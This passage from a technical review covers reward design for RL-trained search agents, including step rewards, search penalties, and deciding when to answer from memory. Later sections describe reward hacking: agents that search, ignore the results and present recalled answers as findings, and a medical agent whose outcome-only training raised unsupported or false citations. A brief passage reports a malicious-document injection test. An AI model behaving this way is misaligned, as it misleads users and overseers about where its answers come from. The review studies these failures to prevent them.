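The reference answer to the earlier question about the birthplace of the singer behind Curious is "McComb, Mississippi". In one hypothetical trajectory, the agent searches, notes that Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and gives that answer. In another, it makes the same searches and notes but answers "Kentwood, Louisiana", where Spears grew up. The table adds two trajectories whose notes contain nothing useful.

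| Final answer | Notes contain the reference | F1 | Search bonus | Evidence credit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | Yes | 1 | 0.1 | Not paid | 1.1 |
| Kentwood, Louisiana | Yes | 0 | Not paid | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| McComb, Mississippi | No | 1 | 0.1 | Not paid | 1.1 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | No | 0.5 | 0.1 | Not paid | 0.6 |

The reward hierarchy never adds the search bonus and the evidence credit together. The first trajectory receives 1.1 rather than 1.3 because the evidence credit applies only when the answer scores 0. The second receives 0.2 rather than 0.3 because the search bonus requires an F1 above 0. An agent that searches, finds nothing and answers correctly from memory therefore receives the same reward as one that found the answer. An agent whose wrong guess happens to include "Mississippi" receives three times as much as one that finds the right evidence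 but misreads it.

The credit makes the most difference when every attempt at a question fails. Without it, a group of five wrong answers gives GRPO no training signal. If one of the five has the reference in its notes, the rewards are 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are +2.0 for that rollout and −0.5 for each of the others. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a credit of 0.02 would produce the same advantages. If another rollout answers correctly, the rewards become 1.1, 0.2, 0, 0, 0. The rollout with only the evidence now has an advantage of −0.14, so training makes it slightly less likely.

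The reward still covers the whole rollout, so it can't identify which query found the evidence. To influence individual searches, SIGHT changes how the rollouts themselves unfold. After each search, it measures how much the results raised the model's log-probability of the reference answer $y^*$:

$$\log P(y^* \mid \text{history, results}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{history}).$$

If the score is below 0, the program adds a hint prompting the agent to identify what is missing and write a new query. It also prompts the agent to try something else when a query closely matches an earlier one. If the score is above 0.5, meaning that the results made the reference answer at least 65% more probable, the program starts a second branch from that point. Zhong and colleagues leave the hints out of the loss, so the model learns to write the better query but not the hint. At test time, the model searches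 without hints.

The ablations below use the 3B model and report exact match and the average number of searches.

| Version of SIGHT | Single-hop | Multi-hop | All seven sets | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 42.5% | 33.4% | 37.3% | 1.71 |
| Without the evidence credit | 40.8% | 33.2% | 36.5% | 1.50 |
| Without notes or evidence credit | 42.3% | 32.8% | 36.9% | 1.66 |
| Without branching | 41.5% | 32.6% | 36.4% | 2.07 |
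| Without hints | 40.9% | 31.8% | 35.7% | 2.03 |

The evidence credit adds 0.9 points overall but only 0.2 on multi-hop questions, where a wrong answer is most likely to follow a good search. Hints matter more. Even the weakest version of SIGHT kept most of its lead over Search-R1, which scored 32.4% with 2.18 searches under the same conditions, so no single component seems responsible for the lead.

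### Scoring each search as it happens

*StepSearch* puts a reward at the end of every search. The reward is the new information in the results minus the share of results that the agent has already seen:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c_{i,t} - m_{i,t-1},\,0) \;-\; \frac{\text{repeated passages}}{\text{passages retrieved}}.$$

The question comes with $n$ reference documents. For document $i$, $c_{i,t}$ is the highest word-based similarity to any passage from search $t$, and $m_{i,t-1}$ is the highest from any earlier search. A search therefore earns credit only for improving on the highest earlier similarity to a reference document.

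For the baseball question, the reference documents would be the two men's pages. Suppose each search returns one passage, with a similarity of 0.6 to its own page and 0.1 to the other.

| Search | Result | New information | Repetition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both names | Hoyer's college career | (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Henry | Henry's birth date | (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
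| Hoyer's birth year | Hoyer's college career | 0 | 1 | −1 |

This separates the three queries, which the outcome reward could not do. But the penalty can also punish a good search. If the search for Henry returned his page, an irrelevant new passage and a repeat of the Hoyer passage, the penalty would be 0.33 and the reward −0.08, even though the agent found what it needed. The penalty is also large compared with the possible gain, because all the new-information rewards in a trajectory add up to at most 1, while each fully repeated search subtracts 1.

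The ablations suggest that the two parts matter differently at different sizes. With the 3B base model, training on the answer alone gave an average exact match of 0.180 over the four multi-hop sets. Adding the new-information reward raised this to 0.298, and adding only the penalty raised it to 0.190. With the 7B base model, removing the penalty from the full reward lowered the average from 0.362 to 0.315, while removing the new-information reward lowered it to 0.340. The version without the penalty was no better than training on the answer alone, which scored 0.322. (The full reward also has a term for queries that resemble reference queries.)

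On the MuSiQue development questions, the 7B StepSearch agent retrieved 85% of the target documents in 5,870 searches, while a Search-R1 agent retrieved 81% in 7,585. Only StepSearch was trained on MuSiQue, which may explain part of the difference.

StepSearch needs training data beyond questions and answers. It uses sub-questions and search queries generated with GPT-4o for MuSiQue, and its reward requires reference documents for each question. IG-Search avoids these annotations. It compares the model's confidence in the reference answer after reading the retrieved documents with its confidence after reading random documents. A useful search should make the correct answer more probable than random text does.

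ReZero, another 2025 system, rewards persistence instead. The agent gets extra reward for searching again after an unsuccessful search, as long as it eventually gives an answer. However, this reward doesn't show the agent what to change, and an agent could collect it by retrying with a query that is no better.

### Training the agent to review its own search

In SARL, when the agent gives an answer during training, the same model reviews the trajectory in a fresh context. It lists the facts the question requires, checks whether the agent looked for each one, and labels the search complete or incomplete. If the label is "incomplete", the program adds the review to the agent's context, and the agent continues searching before it answers again.

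For a rollout with $n$ reviews, Lee and colleagues set the reward to

$$R = r_{\text{final}}\cdot 0.8^{\,n-1} + 0.5\,r_{\text{assess}}.$$

The first term makes a correct final answer worth 1 after one review, 0.8 after two and 0.64 after three. This encourages the agent to search thoroughly before the first review, which matters because the trained agent gets no reviews at test time. The second term depends on what happened to the answer:

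| Before the review | After the review | $r_{\text{assess}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −2 |

The first two rows have the same value so that the agent can't gain by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. Rewarding a right answer that stays right also gives the agent a reason to go back for missing evidence.

SARL averaged 0.429 across ten benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 as judge, compared with 0.342 for the retrained Search-R1. The biggest difference was on 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.645 versus 0.440), where SARL also made twice as many searches (8.6 versus 4.3).

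To test whether more searching alone explained the gain, Lee and colleagues trained a control agent in the same way but replaced the reviews with a random "complete" or "incomplete" message. By the end of training, the control scored 41.2% on the validation questions and SARL scored 55.5%, so the content of the reviews evidently mattered, not just the additional turns.

The quality of the reviews is less clear. Before any of this training, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 73.2% of failed Search-R1 trajectories as incomplete. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can already recognise a flawed search, but a model that labelled every search incomplete would score 100% on this test. They don't give the figure for successful trajectories, and they prompt the model to choose "incomplete" whenever it has reasonable doubt.

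The method also takes longer to train than Search-R1 (51.3 hours compared with 22.1), mainly because the trajectories became 2.5 times as long. It is also sensitive to its settings. With the weight on $r_{\text{assess}}$ reduced from 0.5 to 0.2, the validation score reached 55.5% and then fell to 42.6%.

### How step rewards go wrong

Checking whether retrieved text contains the reference answer takes little compute, but text can contain the answer without supporting it. In the baseball question, the reference answer is one of the two names in the question. Any page that mentions John William Henry II would earn DeSA's retrieval reward, even if it gave neither man's birth date. That reward therefore gives the agent no incentive to keep searching for the dates it needs to compare.

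SIGHT's check is even weaker in one respect, because it looks for the reference answer in notes that the model wrote, and the formula doesn't require the answer to appear in the retrieved passages. If the model's notes contained an answer it remembered, or a list of guesses that included the right one, they would count as evidence.

Rewards of this kind also don't discourage unnecessary searches. DeSA's reward stays at 1 once the answer has appeared, so further searches don't lower it, and until then each additional search is another chance to find the answer string. Wang and colleagues describe their agent's searching after the first stage as slightly exhaustive. StepSearch limits this by rewarding only new information, but it measures that information by similarity to a reference document, which is only a proxy for whether the search helped.

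*OASES* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a frozen judge can become unreliable as the agent changes, because it has to assess searches unlike those it handles well. Scoring searches by the probability the agent assigns to the reference answer avoids a separate judge, but that probability may not match what the agent would write if asked. Training the agent to raise that probability could also teach it to produce the answer before it has enough evidence.

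Their alternative asks the agent to answer the question after every search. The model sees only the question and the trajectory so far, and the program scores its provisional answer with the same measure as the final one. If $\gamma_t$ is the score after search $t$, that search earns

$$r_t = \alpha(\gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1}).$$

Suppose the model starts the baseball question by guessing Hoyer, repeats the guess after the first search, and switches to Henry after finding Henry's birth date. The scores before and after its three searches are 0, 0, 1, 1. The second search earns $\alpha$, and the other two earn nothing. An agent can't increase its total by collecting redundant passages, because the intermediate scores cancel:

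$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \alpha(\gamma_T - \gamma_0).$$

Zhang and colleagues also train the model on the provisional answers, using $\gamma_t$ as the reward, so the evaluator learns from the kinds of searches the agent currently makes. A rollout with $T$ searches requires $T+1$ extra answers, but only during training. They report that OASES beat strong reinforcement learning baselines on five multi-hop question sets, and that training both roles together worked better than freezing the evaluator or training only the search.

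This answers the objection about redundant passages and much of the one about stale judges. It only partly answers the objection about support. The evaluation prompt tells the model to use only the information in the trajectory, but a correct provisional answer can still come from memory or luck. If the model had guessed Henry at the start, all four scores would probably have been 1, and the search that found his birth date would have received no credit. If it had guessed Hoyer and then switched to Henry after an irrelevant passage, that passage would have received the credit.

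## Teaching the agent when to search and when to answer from memory

Over-searching means running searches when the model's memory or earlier results are already enough to answer the question. For example, if a model already knows that John William Henry II is older than Jed Hoyer, looking up their birth dates takes time and doesn't change the answer. Under-searching means answering from memory when the memory is wrong and a search could have helped. An outcome reward penalizes under-searching when it leads to a wrong answer, but it usually doesn't penalize over-searching.

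### What each mistake costs

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ADASEARCH*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in the style of Search-R1, and the resulting agent made 1.64 searches per question. At $5 per 1,000 Google queries, running it on all seven test sets (about 51,700 questions) would cost $424. Their agent, AdaSearch, made 1.08 searches per question, which would reduce the total to $279. It was also 20% faster, although it has to decide whether to search before it starts answering.

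Searching also exposes the agent to bad text. When the researchers put a malicious document at the top of the first set of results, the attack succeeded on 91.7% of questions with the Search-R1 agent, which searched on 97% of them, and on 76.7% with AdaSearch, which searched on 80%. If the attack works only when the agent searches, it succeeded on about 95% of the questions where either agent searched, so AdaSearch was safer because it saw the document less often, not because it was better at ignoring it.

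An agent that answers from memory can be wrong even when it judges its knowledge sufficient. When asked who wrote *Lady Audley's Secret*, the AdaSearch agent judged that it knew the answer and gave "Mrs. Wilkie Collins" without searching. The author is Mary Elizabeth Braddon. Remembered facts can also go out of date, and an answer from memory isn't based on a retrieved document, even if the agent attaches a citation.

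### How often Search-R1 searches without needing to

Lin and colleagues tested the released 7B Search-R1 model and found that it searched on every question. They also prompted it to answer without searching, and counted a question as answerable from memory if this answer exactly matched the reference answer. By this measure, the model could answer 27.6% of questions from memory, averaged over the seven question sets.

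A separate model trained without search also has an accuracy of 27.6% in the same table. This may be a coincidence, but the figure is worth rechecking. A value near 27.6% is plausible, since *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 29.1% for the untrained 7B instruct model, as judged by GPT-4.

Tang and colleagues also saw over-searching develop during training with an outcome reward. By step 50, the agent almost never answered without searching. Later in training, about half of all searches came after the agent had found enough evidence. Over-searching makes sense if a search sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, but outcome rewards don't always produce it. In the multi-agent run described earlier, final-answer rewards led the searcher to stop searching altogether.

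### Scoring the decision to search

Lin and colleagues score the agent's decision to search or answer from memory, treating "answer from memory" as the positive class. Counting searches doesn't show which ones were useful.

| | Memory gives the right answer | Memory gives a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent answers from memory | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP): under-searching |
| Agent searches | False negative (FN): over-searching | True negative (TN) |

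The search-decision F1 is

$$F1_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of answers from memory that were right. Recall $R$ is the share of questions answerable from memory on which the agent didn't search. The F1 computed from $P$ and $R$ is unrelated to the token F1 used to score answers.

Search-R1 has 0% true positives, 0% false positives, 27.6% false negatives and 72.4% true negatives. It never answers from memory, so its F1 is 0. The model trained without search has 27.6% true positives and 72.4% false positives. Its precision is 0.276 and its recall is 1, which gives

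$$F1_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2 \times 0.276 \times 1}{0.276 + 1} \approx 0.433.$$

But the paper reports 27.6 for this model, not 43.3. Averaging over the seven test sets can't explain the difference. A model that never searches always has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to its accuracy $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. This is larger than $p$ unless $p$ is 0 or 1, so the average F1 must be higher than the average accuracy.

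The results for individual test sets have the same problem. The 3B model trained without search has an accuracy of 44.9% on TriviaQA, and its F1 is also printed as 44.9, but the formula gives 62.0. The paper seems to have printed accuracy in place of F1 for models that never search. Applying the formula to each set raises this model's average F1 from 23.1 to 36.2. AdaSearch still does better, at 54.0, but its lead falls from 31 points to 18.

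Even when computed correctly, F1 gives no credit for true negatives, so an agent that never searches scores higher than one that always searches. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right decisions in each column of the table, would give both agents 50%. F1 also weights the two mistakes equally, although a needless search usually costs a fraction of a cent and relying on a false memory produces a wrong answer.

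### How a penalty on searches can backfire

The simplest way to discourage over-searching is to deduct something for each search. Lin and colleagues tested a version they call naive shaping:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda \cdot \text{searches} & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They describe it as a simpler equivalent of *OTC* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025). OTC multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on $m$, the number of searches in the rollout, and $n$, the fewest searches seen for that question during training. If $n$ is 0, the factor is $\cos\big(m\pi/(2m+c)\big)$ for a constant $c$, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the agent searches more. If $n$ is above 0, the reward is highest when the agent makes exactly $n$ searches.

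IKEA, the agent in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (2025), gets a bonus for a correct answer, and the bonus shrinks with each search. It also gets a small reward if it searches before giving a wrong answer. The table compares the three rewards for valid outputs, using Lin and colleagues' settings for naive shaping and IKEA, a limit of three searches, and a hypothetical $c$ of 3 for OTC.

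| Outcome | Naive shaping, λ = 0.05 | OTC, n = 0 | IKEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no search | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Right, one search | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Right, three searches | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, no search | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, at least one search | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

In all three, a lucky guess gets a higher reward than a correct answer that the agent looked up. The F1+ reward described earlier does the opposite. In OTC, a lucky guess can also lower the target, $n$. Once one attempt gets the answer right without searching, $n$ becomes 0, and every search on that question reduces the reward. *CARE-PO* (2026) makes the related criticism that OTC's reference count drifts as the policy changes.

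In theory, a λ of 0.05 discourages only searches that barely help. If one search raises the chance of a right answer from $p_m$ to $p_s$, searching earns a higher average reward whenever $0.95\,p_s > p_m$.

GRPO makes the search penalty much stronger than its size suggests. Suppose all five attempts at an easy question are right, with 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 searches. With a penalty λ of 0.05 per search, the rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of about +1.58, 0, 0, 0 and −1.58. A λ of 0.005 would give the same advantages. On easy questions, GRPO therefore pushes the agent to stop searching about as hard as it pushes for right answers elsewhere, and the habit may carry over to questions that the agent can't answer from memory.

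Lin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results fit it. Naive shaping with a λ of 0.05 cut the average number of searches from the Search-R1 agent's 1.64 to 0.77, and exact match from 38.1% to 33.2%. A penalty five times as large lowered them only slightly further, to 0.67 searches and 32.1%.

The naive-shaping agent skipped searches that it needed. Only 36.1% of its answers from memory were right. When asked which parish contains the Lincolnshire village of Southrey, it answered "Little Sleaford" without searching, while AdaSearch found the correct answer, Bardney, with one search. On questions that no model could answer from memory, the naive-shaping agent searched only 43.3% of the time, compared with 98.5% for Search-R1.

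Tang and colleagues got a worse result with a fixed penalty on searches. Accuracy stayed below that of ordinary outcome training, and the run collapsed at around step 250.

These experiments tested simplified penalties rather than OTC itself. Ji and colleagues report that OTC cut tool calls by up to 73.1% with comparable accuracy. A competing paper, *AdaTIR* (2026), found that OTC consistently lost accuracy. However, it tested a 1.5B model on mathematics with one tool call per problem, so its results may not apply to search.

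A strict limit on the number of searches has a similar problem. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) points out that a small budget can stop the agent before it has what it needs to answer a hard question.

### Training the decision separately

AdaSearch removes the search penalty and trains the decision as a task of its own. The training has two stages:

1. The model practises each question in two modes. It makes ten attempts with a prompt that tells it to answer from memory and five with a prompt that allows searching. The reward is exact match, and GRPO compares attempts only within the same mode.
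2. The researchers sample several answers from memory for each training question. If at least half contain the reference answer, they label the question "yes", and otherwise "no". The model then learns to reason about whether it knows enough and to output the right label, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

At test time, the model first makes the yes-or-no decision. The program then starts a fresh context with the memory prompt or the search prompt.

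The model no longer earns any reward for skipping a necessary search. If the label is "no" and the model outputs "yes", it gets 0, even if its answer would have been correct. But neither stage discourages redundant searches once the agent is in search mode.

Lin and colleagues compared AdaSearch with the search penalties and with decision shaping. Decision shaping adds 0.5 to the ordinary reward when the agent's choice to search or not matches a label from the untrained model. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

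| Method | Exact match | Searches per question | Search-decision F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | 1.64 | 0.1 | 50.0% |
| Naive shaping | 33.2% | 0.77 | 47.3 | 69.7% |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 0.88 | 47.7 | 70.3% |
| Decision shaping | 34.1% | 1.00 | 51.3 | 74.0% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 1.08 | 54.0 | 76.3% |

AdaSearch makes about a third fewer searches than Search-R1 and loses 2 points of accuracy. It makes the best decisions about when to search on both measures, but its accuracy advantage over IKEA is less certain. When the researchers sampled answers instead of always taking the most probable token, AdaSearch scored 35.2% and IKEA scored 35.0%. IKEA also made fewer searches and did better on all three single-fact sets, while AdaSearch did better on the four multi-hop sets. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AdaSearch led by slightly more (39.0% to 37.5%).

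The threshold with the best decision score doesn't give the best accuracy. When Lin and colleagues required 90% of the sampled answers to be right before labelling a question "yes", the decision's F1 score fell from 54.0 to 46.2, but exact match rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, and the average number of searches rose only from 1.08 to 1.21. A developer who cares more about accuracy than search fees would probably choose the stricter threshold.

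It may also be possible to improve the decision without retraining the agent. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, 2026) finds that models often misjudge whether they need a tool. Small estimators that read the model's internal activations made better decisions and improved task performance for most of the open models tested.

### Penalising only the searches that aren't needed

A hypothetical agent shows why it matters which questions the penalty covers. Out of 100 questions, it gets 40 right whether it searches or answers from memory. On the other 60, it's right 40% of the time after three searches and 15% of the time if it guesses. Fewer than three searches don't help. Without a penalty, it searches once on each easy question and three times on each hard one.

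With naive shaping at a λ of 0.25, the largest value that Lin and colleagues tried, searching on a hard question earns an average of 0.40 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.10. Guessing earns 0.15, so the agent stops searching. If the penalty applies only to the 40 easy questions, searching on a hard question earns 0.40, which is more than guessing earns, so the agent keeps searching there.

| Penalty | Searches per question | Right answers out of 100 |
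|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 40 + 24 = 64 |
| On every question | 0 | 40 + 9 = 49 |
| Only on questions answerable from memory | 1.8 | 40 + 24 = 64 |

Applying a penalty like this requires knowing which questions the agent can answer from memory, which SAAS estimates during training. For each question, the current model makes four attempts without a search engine and four with one, and the program uses the results to put the question into one of three classes.

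| Class | Condition | Penalty on a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No search needed | At least two of the four attempts without search are right | 0.05 for every search |
| Search needed | No attempt without search is right, but at least one with search is | 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest that led to a right answer |
| Undetermined | Anything else | None |

Wrong and partly correct answers get no penalty. Tang and colleagues also delay the penalties until the agent's validation score stops improving, so that it first learns to search well and then learns to search less.

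Both precautions seem to matter. The 3B agent's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9% with penalties from the start, and to 42.8% with classes taken from the untrained model and never updated.

The next table compares SAAS with GRPO trained only on the answer's token F1. A GPT-4 judge scored the answers, so the percentages aren't comparable with AdaSearch's exact-match scores.

| Model | GRPO accuracy | GRPO searches | SAAS accuracy | SAAS searches |
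|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 46.5% | 2.26 | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2% | 2.94 | 48.7% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.6% | 2.21 | 52.8% | 1.25 |

SAAS cuts searches by 43% to 67% and lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The 3B agent beats the paper's Search-R1 baseline (45.8% vs. 41.2%), but plain GRPO in the same setup does too, so the penalties aren't the reason for that lead.

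The agent loses more accuracy on multi-hop questions than it does on average. The 7B agent's accuracy barely changed on the three single-fact sets, but it fell from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA and from 49.2% to 45.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its average number of searches per question fell from 3.86 to 1.18, which is probably too few for questions that depend on more than one fact. One possible cause is the "fewest searches" rule. If one attempt looks up one fact and guesses the other, the rule penalises attempts that looked up both.

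SAAS still over-searches. Its 7B agent searched on 46% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 100% for GRPO.

### Storing what the agent finds

AdaSearch and SAAS try to measure what the model knows, and R1-Searcher++, a 2025 successor to R1-Searcher, also tries to increase it. According to Li and colleagues, the model first learns to imitate trajectories that mark which steps use memory and which use retrieved text, with the retrieved text masked. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with an outcome reward and a penalty based on comparing searches within a group of attempts. A separate module rewrites facts from successful searches as if the model had recalled them, and the model trains on the rewritten text.

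Suppose the agent looks up the singer behind the fragrance Curious and finds Britney Spears. The module would turn this into a line of reasoning that states the fact without a search. After enough training on such lines, the model may be able to answer a later question about Curious from memory.

This saves searches on facts that come up repeatedly and don't change, but it's riskier for other facts. A wrong passage can become a wrong memory with no source attached, and a fact that was right during training may later go out of date. The agent would then have to decide which memories to recheck, which is the same decision it already found hard.

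### What "answerable from memory" leaves out

All of these methods depend on a label for whether the model can answer a question from memory, but that ability can change during training. In one of Tang and colleagues' training runs, the share of questions answerable without search rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A label from the start of training would have been wrong for many questions by the end.

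The label also depends on how many answers the researchers sample and how many have to be right. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time will get at least two out of four right about 35% of the time, and SAAS will then penalise searching on that question. Tang and colleagues got the best accuracy, 45.8%, when they required two right answers, compared with 43.1% for one and 43.7% for three. The drop at three is odd, because a stricter requirement penalises searching on fewer questions and shouldn't hurt accuracy. Some of these differences may be variation between runs.

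Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem of guessing. If a question has only two possible answers, like the one about Hoyer and Henry, a model that guesses at random will get at least two out of four samples right 69% of the time, so SAAS would usually class the question as needing no search.

In another example from Lin and colleagues, the AdaSearch agent was asked for Javier Alva Orlandini's occupation. It judged its own knowledge insufficient, searched, and correctly answered "Politician". When the researchers made it answer from memory, it described him as a Mexican politician and expressed uncertainty. He is Peruvian, but the final answer was again "Politician", which matched the reference. The researchers therefore list the search as a mistake, even though the agent's judgment of its own knowledge was correct.

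Finally, the label can go out of date, because an answer the model remembers correctly today may be wrong next year. These experiments can't measure how often that happens because they search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so its memory may be more recent than the documents it retrieves. If the answer to a question changed between those years, the agent could be marked wrong for remembering the new answer and right for looking up the old one. A live search engine would be more likely to return the current answer, and an agent that had learned to skip the search would miss the change.

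## Detecting answers from memory that are presented as research

An agent that never searches is easy to catch because its log contains no queries, but one that searches, doesn't use the results, and presents a remembered answer as something it found is harder to catch. The Search-R1 agent may have done this with Jed Hoyer's birth date in the baseball example, and it still received the full reward.

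### Why recall and research earn the same reward

*Search-G1* (2026) points out that a correct answer doesn't show whether an agent used its documents or made a redundant search and then recalled the answer.

Answering from memory can also get a higher average reward than research. Suppose a model correctly answers a certain kind of question from memory 75% of the time. If it finds the relevant page in 85% of attempts and reads it correctly in 85% of those, research succeeds only about 72% of the time. Training will then favour answering from memory, even though the outcome reward doesn't penalise searching. Adding a search penalty would widen the gap.

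Harmless searches don't change the outcome reward, so training doesn't discourage them. If the agent's prompt or imitation data led it to search, it can keep searching and appear to do research even after its answers no longer depend on what it finds.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents are especially prone to this problem when they use search tools. When an agent runs code, the output is often the answer itself or a visible error. But a search result affects the answer only if the model reads it, and the model can skip reading it without causing an error.

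### When answering from memory is reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the designers didn't intend, so what counts as hacking depends on what they wanted. AdaSearch and SAAS train agents to answer from memory when memory is reliable. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, count answering without a search as a fault, including when the question needs outside or current information.

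Ma and colleagues call the hidden version tool-call hacking. The agent earns a high reward by making well-formed tool calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The clearest sign is that its reasoning and answer stay the same when the search results change in a meaningful way.

They also look for an agent that settles on a few of its available tools. With $K$ tools, of which tool $i$ receives a share $p_i$ of the calls, they calculate

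$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K},$$

which is 1 when the agent uses all the tools equally and 0 when it uses only one. This number fell as DeepResearcher trained. That is weaker evidence of hacking, because one tool may simply work best for the training questions.

An agent may also recall an answer and then look for evidence. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, study a similar problem on science benchmarks and conclude that the same technique can be legitimate in one role and not in another. Testing a remembered answer is fine if the test is conclusive, but it is a hack if the task was to derive the answer and the model only checks that its guess fits some of the constraints, without ruling out alternatives.

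The table applies this to search agents whose task is to research an answer, except in the first row.

| What the agent does | Exact-match reward if right | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers openly from memory, where the designer allows it | 1 | No |
| Recalls an answer, then finds documents that establish it | 1 | No |
| Searches, ignores the results and presents a remembered answer as a finding | 1 | Yes |
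| Attaches a citation that doesn't support the claim | 1 | Yes |

### What outcome-only training did to a medical agent

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured accuracy and support separately in *MedAgent-R1*. Their agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searches clinical guidelines, a medical knowledge graph and PubMed abstracts. It then writes an evidence summary, followed by its answer. Every claim in the summary should cite a numbered search result.

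The agent first learned by imitation from 38,000 trajectories. GPT-4o planned the research and Qwen2.5-72B carried it out, because GPT-4o's own tool calls often had invalid syntax. The researchers kept only trajectories with a right answer and valid tool calls. They also filtered for faithfulness, keeping a trajectory only if an automated checker found that its evidence claims, on average, followed from the retrieved text. Reinforcement learning therefore started from a model trained on fairly well-supported examples.

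From there, the researchers trained one copy with a GRPO reward for correct answers alone and another with a reward that also required support. To compare them, they had GPT-5.5 judge the evidence summaries for 800 questions. The fabrication rate is the share of claims without a citation that supports them. Evidence completeness is an F1 score for the overlap between the agent's claims and a list that physicians wrote for each question. Accuracy is the average over four medical question sets.

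| Model and training | Accuracy | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, imitation | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| 7B, then outcome reward only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| 7B, then gated reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
| 14B, imitation | 73.5% | 15.2% | 66.8 |
| 14B, then outcome reward only | 77.8% | 30.5% | 59.5 |
| 14B, then gated reward | 78.4% | 4.3% | 85.1 |

Outcome-only training raised accuracy by about 5 points and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. The imitation stage didn't cause the increase, since the original 7B model, with standard retrieval and no further training, had a rate of 17.7%, slightly above the imitation-trained model's 16.5%. The released Search-R1 agent's rate was 25.2%, but it had trained on general questions, so the unfamiliar subject may explain some of that.

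An overall quality score would have hidden the drop in factual support. GPT-5.5 also rated the answers from 0 to 5 on five qualities. Outcome-only training raised the average rating from 3.42 to 3.65 and correctness by 0.60, although factual support fell by 0.43. On 1,000 patient conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical advice, the same training raised the accuracy score by 9.5 points and the safety score by only 0.8. The safety score was 13.2 points higher with the gated reward than with the outcome reward.

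"Fabrication" here includes claims with no citation. The models in this evaluation gave citations for 72% to 98% of their claims, so missing citations could account for much of the 31.8%.

The printed example is of this kind. The outcome-only agent was asked how to treat a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. It retrieved one guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. It then wrote, without a citation, that drugs in empagliflozin's class had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. Those events fell by 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The agent's claim about kidney function had no citation either. Readers can notice a missing citation more easily than a false one, so it would help to know how the 31.8% divides between missing and false citations.

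Chen and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where a model already knows many of the answers and the reward checks only the final choice. Their test fits this description, since most of its questions are multiple-choice and cover established medicine. The increase might be smaller on rare diseases or new drugs.

### How the gated reward works

The reward that brought fabrication down to 4.7% is

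$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot\mathbb{I}[r_{\text{faith}}>0] + 0.2\,r_{\text{valid}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{faith}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{concise}}.$$

The accuracy term $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because of the indicator, a right answer earns this credit only if the faithfulness term is positive.

A small language model called DeBERTa estimates the probability that each cited result entails the claim that cites it. A claim's score is the highest probability among its citations, or 0 if it has none. The reward $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average score if every claim scores above 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise. The penalty keeps several well-supported claims from making up for an invented one, as they could in an ordinary average.

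The validity term $r_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of searches that return something relevant to the query. The conciseness term $r_{\text{concise}}$ is minus the number of searches divided by eight, with a minimum of −1. It discourages the agent from collecting many results and citing them all to raise the chance that one passes the check.

The table scores three hypothetical trajectories in which every search returns relevant results. The supported claims have an average score of 0.9.

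| Trajectory | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Validity | Conciseness | Gated reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all claims supported, three searches | 1 | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.04 | 1.61 | 1 |
| Right, one claim unsupported, one search | 0 | −0.25 | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 1 |
| Wrong, all claims supported, three searches | 0 | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0 |

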